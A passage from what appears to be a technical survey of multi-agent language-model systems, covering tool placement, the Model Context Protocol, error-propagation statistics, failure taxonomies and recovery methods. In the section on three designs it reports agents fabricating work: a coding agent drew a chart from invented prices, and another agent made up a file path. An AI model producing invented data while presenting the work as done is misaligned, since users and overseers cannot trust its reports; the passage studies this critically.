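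SMFR was then built to give teams of agents a better chance. Each question contains 30 days of prices for several companies and a list of trades by two to six investors. The system has to find, for example, which investor could have reached a 1% profit earliest. Agents can work on different investors in parallel, but the steps for one investor depend on each other.

The automatic teams still gained little, so the researchers designed a team by hand. One agent turns the question into a fixed form with the investors' names and the profit target. Ordinary code then starts two agents for each investor, one to find the relevant prices and dates and one to do the arithmetic, and compares the investors at the end. With GPT-5, this team solved 96.5% of the questions for $555, compared with 57.0% for $478 with the vote. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, it solved 36.1% instead of 26.1% and cost about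 a third as much. With GPT-4o, it solved 22.6% instead of 22.1% and cost more, because the model kept making mistakes in retrieval and arithmetic.

The 96.5% result shows how much a good division of work can achieve with a strong model, but people who knew the structure of the questions wrote the program that directs this team. Jwalapuram and colleagues did not give a single agent the same steps and comparison code, so the gain may come more from the written procedure than from having several agents.

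## Tools: which agent holds them and which agent calls them

A tool can raise a team's score even when coordination contributes nothing. Wu and colleagues ran AutoGen's built-in pair of agents on all 5,000 test problems in MATH. The pair solved 69.48%, while GPT-4 alone solved 55.18%. The pair also used GPT-4 as its only language model, but added a Python interpreter with an algebra library installed and a loop that sent each program's output or error message back to the model.

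Adding agents without tools had the opposite effect. On the 120 hard problems, a debate system did worse than GPT-4 alone, so the researchers left it out of the full test. On two problems they examined closely, the debate failed all three attempts at each, in one case because of calculation errors. Giving a model an interpreter removes most such errors, but adding a second model that makes the same errors does not.

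The result of a tool call also has to get back to the model. AutoGPT, a single agent that could write code, failed all six attempts because its programs never printed their results. AutoGen's pair of agents got five of six right.

Part of the gain on MATH may come from extra attempts rather than from running code. GPT-4 alone answered without feedback, while the assistant could correct a program after an error. A newer model that calculates more reliably than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, would probably gain less.

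### Separating the proposal from the execution

In AutoGen's 2023 two-agent setup, the assistant proposes code or a function call and the user proxy runs it. Every action on the outside world therefore passes through the user proxy, which the developer can control with ordinary code.

This makes it easier to run code in a sandbox, a closed environment such as a software container, where a program can do little damage to the rest of the machine. The assistant produces only text, so the developer has to isolate only the code that the user proxy runs. Wu and colleagues warn that agents could cause harm by installing packages or changing their surroundings.

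The split also lets a person intervene, because the user proxy can ask for a comment before it runs anything. Wu and colleagues recommend starting with this setting on, even for an application that will eventually run without human input, because it helps the developer find unusual cases. But if the person makes no comment, the code runs, so skipping the question without reading the code in effect approves it.

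An executing agent can also enforce rules. Wu and colleagues built a chess game in which a board agent checks every move that a player proposes and returns an error if the move is illegal. When they removed the board agent and instead told the players to make legal moves, illegal moves disrupted the games.

Since AutoGen's 2025 redesign, the assistant has run its own tools within the same call that produced the request, according to Microsoft's *Agents*. This saves a message, and in a group chat also a speaker selection, but no second agent sees the request before the tool runs. Developers who want to keep requesting and running separate can pair an assistant that only writes code with a CodeExecutorAgent, or add a UserProxyAgent, which passes on a person's input. Magentic-One also separates them, with a Coder that writes programs and a ComputerTerminal that runs them.

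Registering a tool now takes little work. The developer passes the assistant a Python function, and AutoGen builds a schema from the function's name, arguments and written description. For the price tool, the model might receive:

```
name:        get_daily_prices
description: Return the daily high and low prices of a share, with dates
parameters:  ticker (text, required), days (whole number, required)
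```

The model never reads the function's code, so if the description left out "with dates", the model might not use the function to check whether the low came before the high.

By default, the assistant returns the tool's raw output as its answer. The developer can add a step in which the model puts the output into words, but that summary might omit the dates in the raw table. The assistant also runs tools in parallel by default when the model requests several in one response. Microsoft suggests turning this off when one call could interfere with another, such as when one writes a file that the other reads.

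### Who holds the price tool

The share-price team needs tools to fetch prices, run calculations and write a file. The developer can give all three tools to every agent, give each specialist its own, or wrap the specialists as tools for a planner.

| Placement | Who can fetch prices | How the prices reach the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent holds every tool | Any agent | The analyst can fetch them itself |
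| Each specialist holds its own tools | The fetcher | In a message from the fetcher |
| A planner calls specialists as tools | The fetcher, when the planner calls it | The fetcher returns them to the planner, which passes them on |

If every agent holds every tool, an analyst agent that finds a date missing can look it up without going through another agent. The drawback is that each agent's model has to process every tool description on every call. *AgentX* (Tokal, Jha and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of organising agents. The tool descriptions for one of its applications, which only downloads share prices and draws a chart, came to 1,784 tokens. Over 20 model calls, that adds 35,680 input tokens, whether one agent makes all the calls or four agents make five each. If each of four specialists held a quarter of the descriptions, the total would be 20 × 446 = 8,920. Long lists of similar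 tools may also lead to wrong choices, as Li found with skills.

Giving specialists their own tools also limits the damage from a bad decision. If only the writer can change files, a fetcher misled by a web page cannot delete them. The fetcher could still pass the misleading instruction to the writer, so the writer's tool needs its own checks.

The price of this arrangement is that the analyst depends on the fetcher's message and has no tool with which to fill a gap.

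AutoGen's AgentTool turns an agent into a tool. The planner's model receives a name and description, as it would for any function, and passes a task as the argument. The wrapped agent does the task with its own tools and returns a result. According to Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.tools*, the developer can have the tool return only the agent's last message or all of its messages, each labelled with its source. Returning all the messages would preserve the dated price table, but they would stay in the planner's history for the rest of the run.

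In AutoGen, such a planner cannot call several agents at once. A wrapped agent keeps its history between calls, and two simultaneous calls would conflict, so Microsoft tells developers to disable parallel tool calls when they use AgentTool. A planner researching a merger with three wrapped analysts must therefore run them one after another, which takes longer than having them read different sources at the same time.

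### The Model Context Protocol

A tool written as a Python function for AutoGen would need new connecting code for each additional framework. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced, removes most of this work. Whoever maintains a tool runs an MCP server, and any host (an application that contains an MCP client) can use the tool.

A typical call has four steps:

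1. The client gets the names, descriptions and arguments of the server's tools.
2. The host gives this list to the model.
3. The model writes a tool call, and the client sends it to the server.
4. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the host adds to the agent's history.

For the share-price task, the main part of the request in step 3 would look like this:

```
{"method": "tools/call",
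 "params": {"name": "get_daily_prices",
            "arguments": {"ticker": "AAPL", "days": 30}}}
```

With MCP, the model proposes a tool call and the server executes it, so the two steps are again split, this time between programs instead of agents. An AutoGen developer connects an assistant to a server through a component called McpWorkbench (unrelated to the Workbench benchmark). The developer decides which agents hold the tools, and can connect every agent to the same server or give each specialist its own.

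The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets models find and use tools without a person choosing them. Its specification recommends, using the word "SHOULD", that a human always be able to deny a call, but an application can leave this check out. Since every call passes through a client in the host, a developer can add one approval step there for all the agents, with or without a planner.

A July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed the sessions that tied a series of requests together. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it. If a server has to keep information between requests, a tool can return a handle, a short identifier that the model includes in later calls.

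Before this change, keeping track of sessions took extra work. Tokal and colleagues ran their servers as cloud functions, which start when a request arrives and keep no lasting local files. They had to store a session identifier in a database so that all the agents in one run could reach the same temporary files.

Handles could also help teams whose messages lose data. A fetcher could send the analyst the handle of a price table in a few tokens, and the analyst could open the full table with a tool call if the server accepts the handle from a second agent. But a careless summary could leave out the handle as easily as the dates.

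Running tools remotely can slow them down. In Tokal and colleagues' tests, a Python program took 0.7 seconds on the local machine and 3.4 seconds as a cloud function. The difference matters little if each model call takes several seconds, but it adds up for an agent that runs dozens of short programs.

### Three designs on the same tool servers

Because MCP separates tools from agents, researchers can give different designs the same tools. Tokal and colleagues did this with three designs running on GPT-4o-mini: a single agent, Magentic-One, and their own AgentX. They rebuilt Magentic-One in AutoGen, replacing its standard workers with one agent per MCP server, so each specialist held its own tools.

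In AgentX, one agent splits the request into stages, a planner writes the steps and selects the tools for each stage, and an executor carries out the steps. The executor is given only the tools selected for that stage, and afterwards it summarises what the later stages need. Selecting tools for each stage is a compromise between giving one agent every tool and dividing the tools among specialists.

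The researchers tested the three designs on three tasks: searching the web and summarising the results, drawing a chart of three companies' share prices, and writing a report on a research paper. Each task had three versions, and the researchers ran every design until it had five successes on each version. A design's success rate on a task is therefore 15 divided by its number of runs.

| Result with local servers | Single agent | AgentX | Magentic-One |
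|---|---|---|---|
| Web search: success | 100% | 80% | 75% |
| Web search: quality score out of 100 | 86.1 | 86.7 | 89.1 |
| Web search: model cost per run, relative to the single agent | 100% | 54% | 59% |
| Share-price chart: success | 100% | 66% | 42% |
| Share-price chart: model cost per run, relative to the single agent | 100% | 115% | 82% |

(The chart costs are for the version with Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft.)

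Magentic-One needed about 36 runs to draw 15 acceptable charts. Its finance agent downloaded the prices, but often passed on only a message that it had retrieved them. The coding agent then drew the chart from invented numbers and left a comment to replace them with real data. In other runs, the finance agent passed on only a small fraction of the prices. The researchers counted those runs as successes but gave them lower quality scores. The single agent did not have this problem, because the prices were already in its history when it wrote the chart program.

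The teams cost less than the single agent on the web search because they read fewer tokens. The single agent kept every page it opened in its history, and it opened pages about 10 times per run, compared with 6.4 times for Magentic-One and 3.9 for AgentX. On the version about computing devices, the single agent read 54,688 tokens, Magentic-One 25,194 and AgentX 22,488.

If failed runs cost as much as successful ones, AgentX's cost per successful web search was about 68% of the single agent's (0.54 / 0.80), and Magentic-One's was about 79% (0.59 / 0.75). On the chart task, the cost per success was about 1.7 times the single agent's for AgentX and twice as much for Magentic-One. Magentic-One's chart runs looked cheap partly because the team had dropped the data. On the research reports, the three designs cost about the same.

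The single agent was usually the fastest. For a web search about packaging materials, it took 43.5 seconds, while AgentX took 81.8. Magentic-One spent about 30 seconds per web search outside its model and tool calls. Tokal and colleagues attribute this delay to AutoGen and the monitoring software they attached to it, so part of the delay comes from their setup. Without the delay, Magentic-One and AgentX were about equally fast.

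Specialists could also act before they had what they needed. In three of the 15 research-report runs, Magentic-One's search agent passed control on before it had downloaded the paper, and the next agent made up a file path. The planner noticed the error and sent the work back. Its plans for these reports also included checking that the finished file existed and was not empty, but the team did not do this in any of the runs.

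AgentX's filter caused a different problem. When the summarising stage included the file-writing tool, the executor sometimes wrote the file during that stage, and the next stage wrote it again.

Small changes in tool descriptions greatly changed the agents' behaviour. With the original description of the tool that opens web pages, none of the three designs used it for web searches. Tokal and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to use it after a search when it needed more detail, and all three designs then did so. They left that sentence out of the cloud version, where the single agent and AgentX again did not use the tool. Magentic-One still did, because its planner had a separate description of the agent that held the tool. The wording of one tool description can therefore cause a difference between two designs.

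The single agent had higher success rates, but the tests covered only short tasks with a small model from 2024. The single agent could also make up to 25 attempts per run, whereas AgentX had no procedure for recovering from errors. GPT-4o-mini graded its own work, so the quality scores are weak evidence.

### Do tool-heavy tasks count against teams?

In the scaling study, which covers more models and tasks, Kim and colleagues conclude that teams perform worse on tasks with many tools. Their evidence is a term in their fitted equation that multiplies a design's efficiency by the number of tools, with a coefficient of −0.096 (p = 0.002).

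The coefficient is negative, which suggests that the term favours teams on tool-heavy tasks. A single agent has the highest efficiency, at 0.466, compared with 0.132 for a debate and 0.120 for a team with a planner. If everything else in the equation stays the same, the negative coefficient lowers the single agent's predicted score as the number of tools grows.

The statistical evidence is weak in either direction. The coefficient passes the study's correction for testing many effects at once, with p = 0.026. But when Kim and colleagues allow for the similarity of results from the same benchmark, p rises to 0.205. There are only six benchmarks, each with its own number of tools, so the equation cannot separate the effect of tools from other differences between the tasks. Sorting the benchmarks by number of tools shows no clear trend:

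| Benchmark | Tools | Single agent | Change with a planner | Change with a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 2 | 0.344 | −19.2% | −6.5% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 3 | 0.318 | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| PlanCraft | 4 | 0.568 | −50.3% | −41.5% |
| Finance Agent | 5 | 0.349 | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7 | 0.522 | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Workbench | 16 | 0.629 | −1.2% | +5.6% |

On Workbench, which has the most tools, the debate scored 0.664, a single agent 0.629 and the planner's team 0.621. The debate solved three or four more tasks in every 100 than the single agent, although teams should suffer most clearly where there are the most tools. Elsewhere, the paper recommends decentralised teams for tasks with many tools, on the grounds that working in parallel outweighs the lost efficiency. For the hybrid design on Workbench, it gives both a drop of 1.2% and a score of 0.21. A 1.2%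 drop would leave the score at about 0.62, so one of the two figures must be wrong.

The planner did badly on Terminal-Bench, where agents have only two tools, one to run a command and one to submit an answer. Kim and colleagues suggest that having few tools limits what a planner can add, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that many tools hurt teams. More than half of the average drop came from one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fell from 45% alone to 10% in a planner's team. Each score comes from 20 tasks, so GPT-5's rise from 30% to 45% could easily be chance, and so could many of the falls.

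Kim and colleagues attribute the supposed penalty to the fixed token budget. Tool-heavy work takes a lot of reasoning to choose tools, interpret their output and correct mistakes, and a team has to divide its tokens among several agents. Suppose each tool call takes 300 tokens of reasoning. With 4,800 tokens, a single agent can make 16 calls, but three workers with 1,600 tokens each can make only five. The team can still finish a task made up of three independent parts of five calls each. But if the task is a chain of eight calls, each depending on the last, no worker can complete it alone, and the workers have to spend some of their tokens passing partial results to each other.

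This mechanism is plausible, but it depends more on the length of the chain and the size of the budget than on the number of tools. Workbench has 16 tools but few steps that must happen in a fixed order, which may be why the debate's performance did not suffer there. Testing the explanation would require giving the same teams the same tasks while varying the number of tools and the budget. Kim and colleagues varied the number of tools only by switching benchmarks, and they kept the budget fixed.

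## Reliability: how errors start, spread and get caught

In a team with a planner, every worker's result passes through the planner before it reaches the answer. The planner can therefore catch workers' mistakes, but nobody is as well placed to catch the planner's own. A small calculation shows how good a planner has to be for its checks to be worth having.

### An error model with four workers

Suppose a task has four parts, each part goes to one worker, and each worker gets its part wrong with probability 0.1. If a single wrong part spoils the answer and nobody checks, the team fails with probability

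1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34.

Now let a planner find and repair 70% of the workers' errors. Each part stays wrong with probability 0.03, and the team fails with probability 1 − 0.97⁴ = 0.11. But the plan itself may be wrong, for example because it leaves the date check out of the share-price task. If that happens with probability q, the team fails with probability

1 − (1 − q) × 0.97⁴.

At q = 0.1 this is 0.20. The benefit disappears when (1 − q) × 0.97⁴ falls to 0.9⁴, at q ≈ 0.26, so a planner that gets more than about a quarter of its plans wrong is worse than having no checks. With ten workers the break-even point rises to about 0.53 because there are more errors to catch, although a plan for ten workers is probably harder to get right.

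| Arrangement of four workers | Chance that the team fails |
|---|---|
| No checks | 0.34 |
| Planner catches 70% of errors; plan always right | 0.11 |
| Planner catches 70% of errors; plan wrong 10% of the time | 0.20 |
| As above, but the planner cannot see half of the workers' errors | 0.31 |
| Chain of peers, each catching 70% of the previous agent's errors | 0.18 |

In the chain, nobody checks the last agent's work, so the failure rate is 1 − 0.97³ × 0.9, or about 18%. A planner is more reliable than this chain only if its plan is wrong less than about 7% of the time. The comparison favors the peers, though, because they can also split a task badly and the model leaves out that error.

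All of these figures depend on four assumptions: workers err independently, the planner is equally likely to catch any error, a wrong plan is unrelated to the workers' errors, and the planner never damages correct work. Agents that run on the same model probably violate most of them. One of the main risks Reid and colleagues list for agent teams is "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.

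Weaknesses shared among the workers can lower the team's failure rate. If the four workers always failed together, the unchecked team would fail only 10% of the time. But weaknesses that the planner shares with the workers make its check less effective. In the fourth row of the table, the planner cannot recognise half of the workers' errors because it would have made them too. It catches 70% of the rest, and almost all of the benefit disappears.

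### What the 17.2 measures

The most quoted figures on how errors spread come from the scaling study by Kim and colleagues, who report "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for a debate, 5.1 for a hybrid team and 4.4 for a team with a planner. The first figure cannot mean that a team fails 17 times as often as a single agent.

If one bad agent is enough to spoil the result, a team of n agents fails at most n times as often as one agent, whether or not their errors are independent. That limit is 3 for the study's independent teams, which had three agents each, and 4 for a team of four. The study's single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, so even a team that failed every time would fail only 1 / 0.534 = 1.87 times as often. A team can fail 17.2 times as often as a single agent only if the single agent fails less than 6% of the time.

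The 17.2 is the trace-level version of the measure, an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures caused. Kim and colleagues put the task-level version, the ratio of failure rates, at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Their own mean success rates give slightly lower values:

| | Independent | Debate | Hybrid | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace-level amplification | 17.2 | 7.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Task-level ratio, from mean success rates | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.01 |

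The task-level ratio stays close to 1 partly because of the ceiling and partly because it depends only on whether the task failed. An agent that makes a mistake, uses 2,000 tokens on it and then recovers raises the trace-level figure but not the task-level one. Averaging also hides large differences between tasks. For the planner's team, the ratio is 0.57 on Finance Agent, where teams did well, and 1.66 on PlanCraft, where they did badly.

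The trace-level figure measures the work caused by coordination failures, yet it is highest for independent agents. These agents never exchange messages, and Kim and colleagues count no coordination failures for them. They also explain the 17.2 as errors that reach the output uncorrected, which is different from wasted work. They report a confidence interval for it (14.3 to 20.1) but no formula alongside it.

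A more direct measure in the same study is the rate of factual errors. Teams whose members check each other, through a planner or through debate, made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, and 31.4% fewer on Finance Agent, where another agent can recompute the numerical answers. Independent agents made 4.6% more. These results are good evidence that checking helps, but a 4.6% increase is far smaller than a factor of 17.

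Trace-level amplification did not predict success either. In the equation that Kim and colleagues fitted to all 260 configurations, its direct effect (0.014, p = 0.658) and its interaction with the number of tools (p = 0.332) were both close to zero. Only its interaction with the single agent's score was significant (−0.080, p = 0.022), but not after correction for testing many effects at once. Kim and colleagues suggest that efficiency and overhead better explain the differences between designs, but neither had a significant direct effect.

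They also sorted errors into four kinds. A logical contradiction is an agent asserting both a claim and its opposite. Numerical drift is a calculation that ends more than 5% from the true value. Context omission is forgetting something established earlier in the run. Coordination failure covers misread messages and conflicts over who does what.

| Error rate | Baseline range | Independent | Debate | Planner | Hybrid |
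|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical contradiction | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% | Not reported |
| Numerical drift | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 26.4% |
| Context omission | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% | Not reported |
| Coordination failure | None | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 12.4% |

The planner's team does best or ties for best among the designs whose agents communicate. Kim and colleagues report that it reduces context omission by 66.8% and numerical drift by 24%, but those figures hold only against the top of each baseline range. Against the bottom, the reductions are 47% and 12%. Despite the planner's advantage over the debate in this table, the debate had a slightly higher success rate overall. The hybrid gives agents the most ways to talk to each other and has by far the most coordination failures.

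### Fourteen ways to fail

The usual reference for where errors begin is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Expert annotators built its categories from what they saw in records of runs. Their agreement on the labels reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model then applied the labels to 1,642 runs.

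The runs came from seven systems: MetaGPT, ChatDev, Magentic-One, AG2, HyperAgent (which repairs software), AppWorld (whose agents operate everyday apps) and OpenManus (a general assistant).

| Class | Failure modes, with their share of all labelled failures | Class total |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps 15.7%; not knowing when to stop 12.4%; disobeying the task specification 11.8%; losing conversation history 2.8%; disobeying the role 1.5% | 44.2% |
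| Misalignment between agents | Acting against its own reasoning 13.2%; drifting off the task 7.4%; not asking for clarification 6.8%; restarting the conversation 2.2%; ignoring another agent's input 1.9%; withholding information 0.85% | 32.3% |
| Task verification | Verifying wrongly 9.1%; verifying too little or not at all 8.2%; stopping too early 6.2% | 23.5% |

Several of the most common faults can also occur in a single agent, which might repeat a step, fail to stop when it should or act against its own reasoning. Withholding information, which needs at least two agents, is the rarest of the fourteen. This seems at odds with AgentAsk's finding that missing data made up 29.1% of handoff errors, but AgentAsk counted only errors at handoffs, and a language model labelling whole runs may miss a detail that no agent mentioned.

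These are shares of failures, so they don't measure how often a system fails, and they combine seven products with different models, tasks and prompts. They also differ between versions, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still gives the older class totals of 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%, from an analysis of about 200 runs.

MAST is less informative about peers than about teams with a planner. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), MAST's categories come from systems that share an orchestrator and a workspace, and three of them (repeating steps, losing history and restarting the conversation) do not arise when each agent holds its own context. Those three make up 20.7% of MAST's labelled failures. The claim seems too strong for repeated steps, since an agent with a private history can also repeat itself. But agents with private information do fail in ways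 that MAST leaves out, such as when one agent has an ability that no other agent ever discovers.

Some teams fail before reaching any answer because a model replies in the wrong format. *MASLab* (2025) tested AgentVerse, which recruits a group of agents for each task, with a 14-billion-parameter model. On MATH problems, 57% of its failures were replies in the wrong format, often at the step where the model had to list the agents to recruit. Ordinary code can detect this kind of error at once, and stronger models should make it less often.

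Failed verification is harder to detect and seems to matter more. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's labels to the runs of agents that carry out investigations, and compared the runs that succeeded with those that failed:

| Runs in which an agent verified something wrongly | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

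No other failure mode separated failed runs from successful ones as sharply as wrong verification did with all three models. Part of this gap follows from the definition, because a run that approves a wrong final answer has failed. But with the model that showed the smallest gap, half of the successful runs also contained a wrong verification, so an agent's claim to have checked a result is poor evidence that the result is correct.

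Developers can reduce such failures without changing models. When Cemri and colleagues rewrote ChatDev's role instructions, its success rate on small programming projects rose by 9.4 percentage points. Changing its workflow to strengthen the final checks raised the rate by 15.6 points.

### One faulty agent

Taxonomies describe failures after they happen, whereas Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) caused them deliberately in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They made one agent in a team faulty and measured how far the team's score fell. One method rewrites the agent's instructions so that it makes errors that are hard to spot. The other intercepts its messages and replaces some of the lines or sentences (a fifth by default) with wrong ones. The other agents are not told that one is faulty.

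The experiments covered six systems running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o and four kinds of task: writing code, solving trick arithmetic questions, translating, and judging which of two answers is better.

| Structure | Systems | Faulty agent | Average drop, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: each agent passes work to the next | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | The coder | 23.7 |
| Flat: agents talk both ways | CAMEL, SPP | The assistant or programmer | 10.5 |
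| Hierarchical: one agent above a group that talks | MAD, AgentVerse | A debater or solver | 5.5 |

(The paper's conclusion gives the hierarchical design drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, which are hard to reconcile with an average of 5.5.)

The result is not clear evidence for a central planner, because the hierarchical systems are not typical planner-led teams. In MAD, two debaters answer the same question and a judge chooses between them. Huang and colleagues attribute the resilience to an agent at the top that sees several versions of the answer from agents doing the same subtask, which is a form of redundancy. A planner that gives the prices to one worker and the arithmetic to another has only one version of each, so unless it checks the work itself, it is as exposed to a bad worker as a chain is. The chain's score suffers in a similar way because only one agent in MetaGPT,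 the engineer, writes the code.

Huang and colleagues' labels are also debatable, because they class CAMEL as flat although its AI user is in effect a planner. Their main experiment tested faults only in agents that did the work, not in the judge.

Making an instruction-giver faulty did more damage than making the agent that carried out the instructions faulty. On coding tasks, CAMEL scored 25.3 with a faulty AI user and 29.3 with a faulty assistant, while MetaGPT scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty coder. These gaps are only seven or eight problems out of 164, so they are suggestive at most, but the four-worker model shows the same pattern. In that model, a 10% chance of a bad plan adds 9 points to the team's failure rate, while a worker's 10% chance of error adds only about 3 after the planner's checks.

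Errors reduced performance most on code, by an average of 22.6 points, compared with 9.9 for arithmetic and about 5 each for translation and judging answers. Code that ran but did the wrong thing caused more harm than code with broken syntax. Broken syntax hardly affected Self-collaboration because it runs its code through a compiler. The $4,000 in the share-price task is an error of the more harmful kind, since the script that produces it runs without crashing.

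Agents also trusted what other agents wrote about the work more than the work itself. In one case, agents found a fault in a piece of code but accepted the same code when a comment said the bug had been fixed. All six systems were vulnerable to this. Similarly, a fetcher that adds "dates checked" to its report could lead the analyst to skip its own check.

Planted errors sometimes improved results. When an agent noticed an obvious mistake and asked for a correction, the rewrite occasionally fixed an older mistake too. In MAD's debates, an odd answer could break up a repetitive discussion. With GPT-3.5, MAD's score for judging answers rose by up to 12.1% when one debater's messages contained planted errors.

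Errors can spread through agreement even when no agent is faulty. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases from teams of agents that estimated probabilities for market questions. In a group whose members criticised each other's estimates, one agent held the correct minority view and gave it up under pressure to align. In a pipeline, later agents turned thin evidence from earlier ones into a confident probability because none of them asked whether anything supported it. These individual cases illustrate the mechanisms but don't show how common they are.

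### A planner that told its team to wait

A central planner keeps the team's only complete record of progress. If the record is wrong, every worker acts on it. *DynaHMRC* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which this happened to a team of simulated robots.

In COHERENT, the planner is a single language model that sees what all the robots see and issues every action. In one task, a fixed robot arm, a mobile robot with an arm, and a drone had 30 steps to put a book, a fork and a bar of soap into a tray.

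| Step | What the planner recorded or ordered | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Book and toothpaste count as progress | Toothpaste was not on the list |
| 19–26 | Book, toothpaste and soap are in the tray, so the robots should wait | The fork was still missing |
| 27 | The fixed arm should pick up the fork | The arm could not see a fork |
| 28–29 | The other two robots should search new places | The fork was not there |
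| 30 | The run ends | The fork was never found |

The planner seems to have counted three objects without checking that they were the right three. The mobile robot and the drone could have spent those eight steps looking for the fork, but neither had the authority to decide that the work was unfinished. A stall counter like Magentic-One's might not have helped, since the planner was treating the work as finished.

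Yu and colleagues instead propose DynaHMRC, in which each robot has its own language model. The robots describe their abilities, propose ways of dividing the work and vote for a leader. If the vote stays tied after several rounds, another model picks the leader. The leader proposes the division of labour and updates it in periodic group discussions, but each robot chooses its own actions based on what it sees and the messages it receives. The design is therefore a compromise between central planning and peer-to-peer coordination, and the leader can make a mistake without stopping the other robots.

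To test recovery, Yu and colleagues disconnected one robot without warning while the team packed objects. The table shows the success rates:

| Robot lost at | COHERENT: central planner | CoELA: peers, no leader | DynaHMRC with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | 11.1% | 13.9% | 25.0% |
| Step 5 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 57.5% |
| Step 13 | 16.7% | 11.1% | 58.3% |

DynaHMRC did best each time, though its lead after a loss at step 5 was small. CoELA, which also has no central planner, did worse than COHERENT in two of the three cases. Leaving out the planner was therefore not enough to make a team robust, and DynaHMRC's advantage more likely comes from how its robots share what they know and redivide the work.

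The result also comes from a bigger budget, since DynaHMRC used about 1.8 times as many tokens as COHERENT with the same model, in more and shorter calls. Yu and colleagues did not give the central planner the same budget, which it could have used to check its progress record against the list of objects. The toothpaste run is a single failure of a rival system that they picked out for study, so it shows how a planner can leave a team idle but does not show how often this happens.

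A team without a planner can have other single points of failure. In DynaHMRC, the same robot leads for the whole task, so if it dropped out, the others could go on acting but would presumably get no new division of labour. In a shared workspace such as DeLM's, one false entry can end up in several agents' solutions. If all the agents use the same model from the same provider, an outage stops them all, however they are organised.

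### Four ways to recover

When something goes wrong, a team can change its plan, rely on another agent to spot the mistake, go back to a saved state or ask a person.

| Method | What it can repair | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning | An approach that visibly isn't working | Wrong work that looks like progress | Planner calls; any findings the new plan leaves out |
| Peer checking | Mistakes that another agent can recognise | Blind spots that the agents share | Extra model calls for each message |
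| Restart from a saved state | Crashes, timeouts and lost connections | Errors already in the saved state | Storage; repeating the work since the last save |
| Human approval | Misread requests; errors that all the models make | Whatever a tired reviewer accepts | A person's time; waiting |

Replanning, as in Magentic-One's outer loop, depends on the planner detecting that it is stuck. In the robot run, it did so at step 27 of 30. A separate trigger written in ordinary code would help. One line comparing the recorded objects with the requested ones would have rejected the toothpaste at step 9. *Maat* (2026) proposes such checks at every handoff. Fixed rules test whether a message has all its required fields and whether the names in it match those in earlier messages, and a circuit breaker halts a run that looks unhealthy. These rules catch only what a developer has specified, but they don't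 miss errors for the same reasons the model does.

Peer checking has the best experimental support. Huang and colleagues added two kinds of check to Self-collaboration, the three-agent coding chain. A "challenger" instruction allows each agent to dispute what it receives, and an "inspector" is an extra agent that reads every message and corrects it. The figures are the percentage of coding problems solved:

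| | No extra checks | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Agent with faulty instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Errors planted in messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The two checks recovered between 76% and 96% of the lost performance and did little harm when nothing was wrong. Neither needs a planner, so peers can use them too. However, the errors were planted, and a model that would never have made a given mistake is well placed to spot it. It may be worse at catching its own natural mistakes, so the 70% catch rate in the four-worker model may be less pessimistic than these results suggest. The inspector also has to read every message, so it adds 20 model calls to a chat of 20 messages.

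Saving a run's state lets a team of agents resume after a crash instead of starting again. Suppose that a run needs 100 steps, and each step has a 2% chance of crashing the program. A team that starts again after each crash will take 327 steps on average to finish, while one that saves its state after every step will take about 102. For a run of 20 steps, the averages are about 25 and 20, so saving matters mainly for long runs. What to save depends on the design. With a planner, the ledger and the list of open assignments may be enough, while a handoff team has to save the shared conversation and which agent was active. When peers work in parallel, their saved states have to be consistent with one another.

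Restarting from a saved state does not correct wrong information in that state. If it contains an incorrect figure of $4,000, the restarted agents will keep using $4,000. Somebody has to work out when the mistake happened so that the developer can restart from a state saved before it. A restart can also repeat a completed action, such as a refund, unless the program records that it was done.

A person is the one checker whose mistakes are unlikely to match the model's. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) identifies three places for human checks, which correspond to MAST's three classes of failure: the task and role specifications, the handoffs, and the criteria for finishing. In the four-worker model, a person who reads only the plans and catches half of the bad ones lowers the team's failure rate from 0.20 to 0.16. A person who instead reads only the final answers and catches half of the wrong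 ones lowers it to 0.10, provided that the team can then correct them.

Checking the plan wastes less work than checking the final answer, because a user can reject a plan before the system has done much, whereas rejecting an answer wastes the whole run. Errors are also easier to spot in a plan. A user who reads "find the low and the high, multiply the difference by 200" can see that the dates are missing without looking at a single price, but the finished file contains only a number. Both figures assume that the person keeps catching half of the errors, and the participants who tested He and colleagues' plan editor checked less carefully as they tired. If the reviewer of final answers catches only one error in ten, the failure rate rises back to 0.18, and the review still adds delay.

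## Long-running teams in software and research

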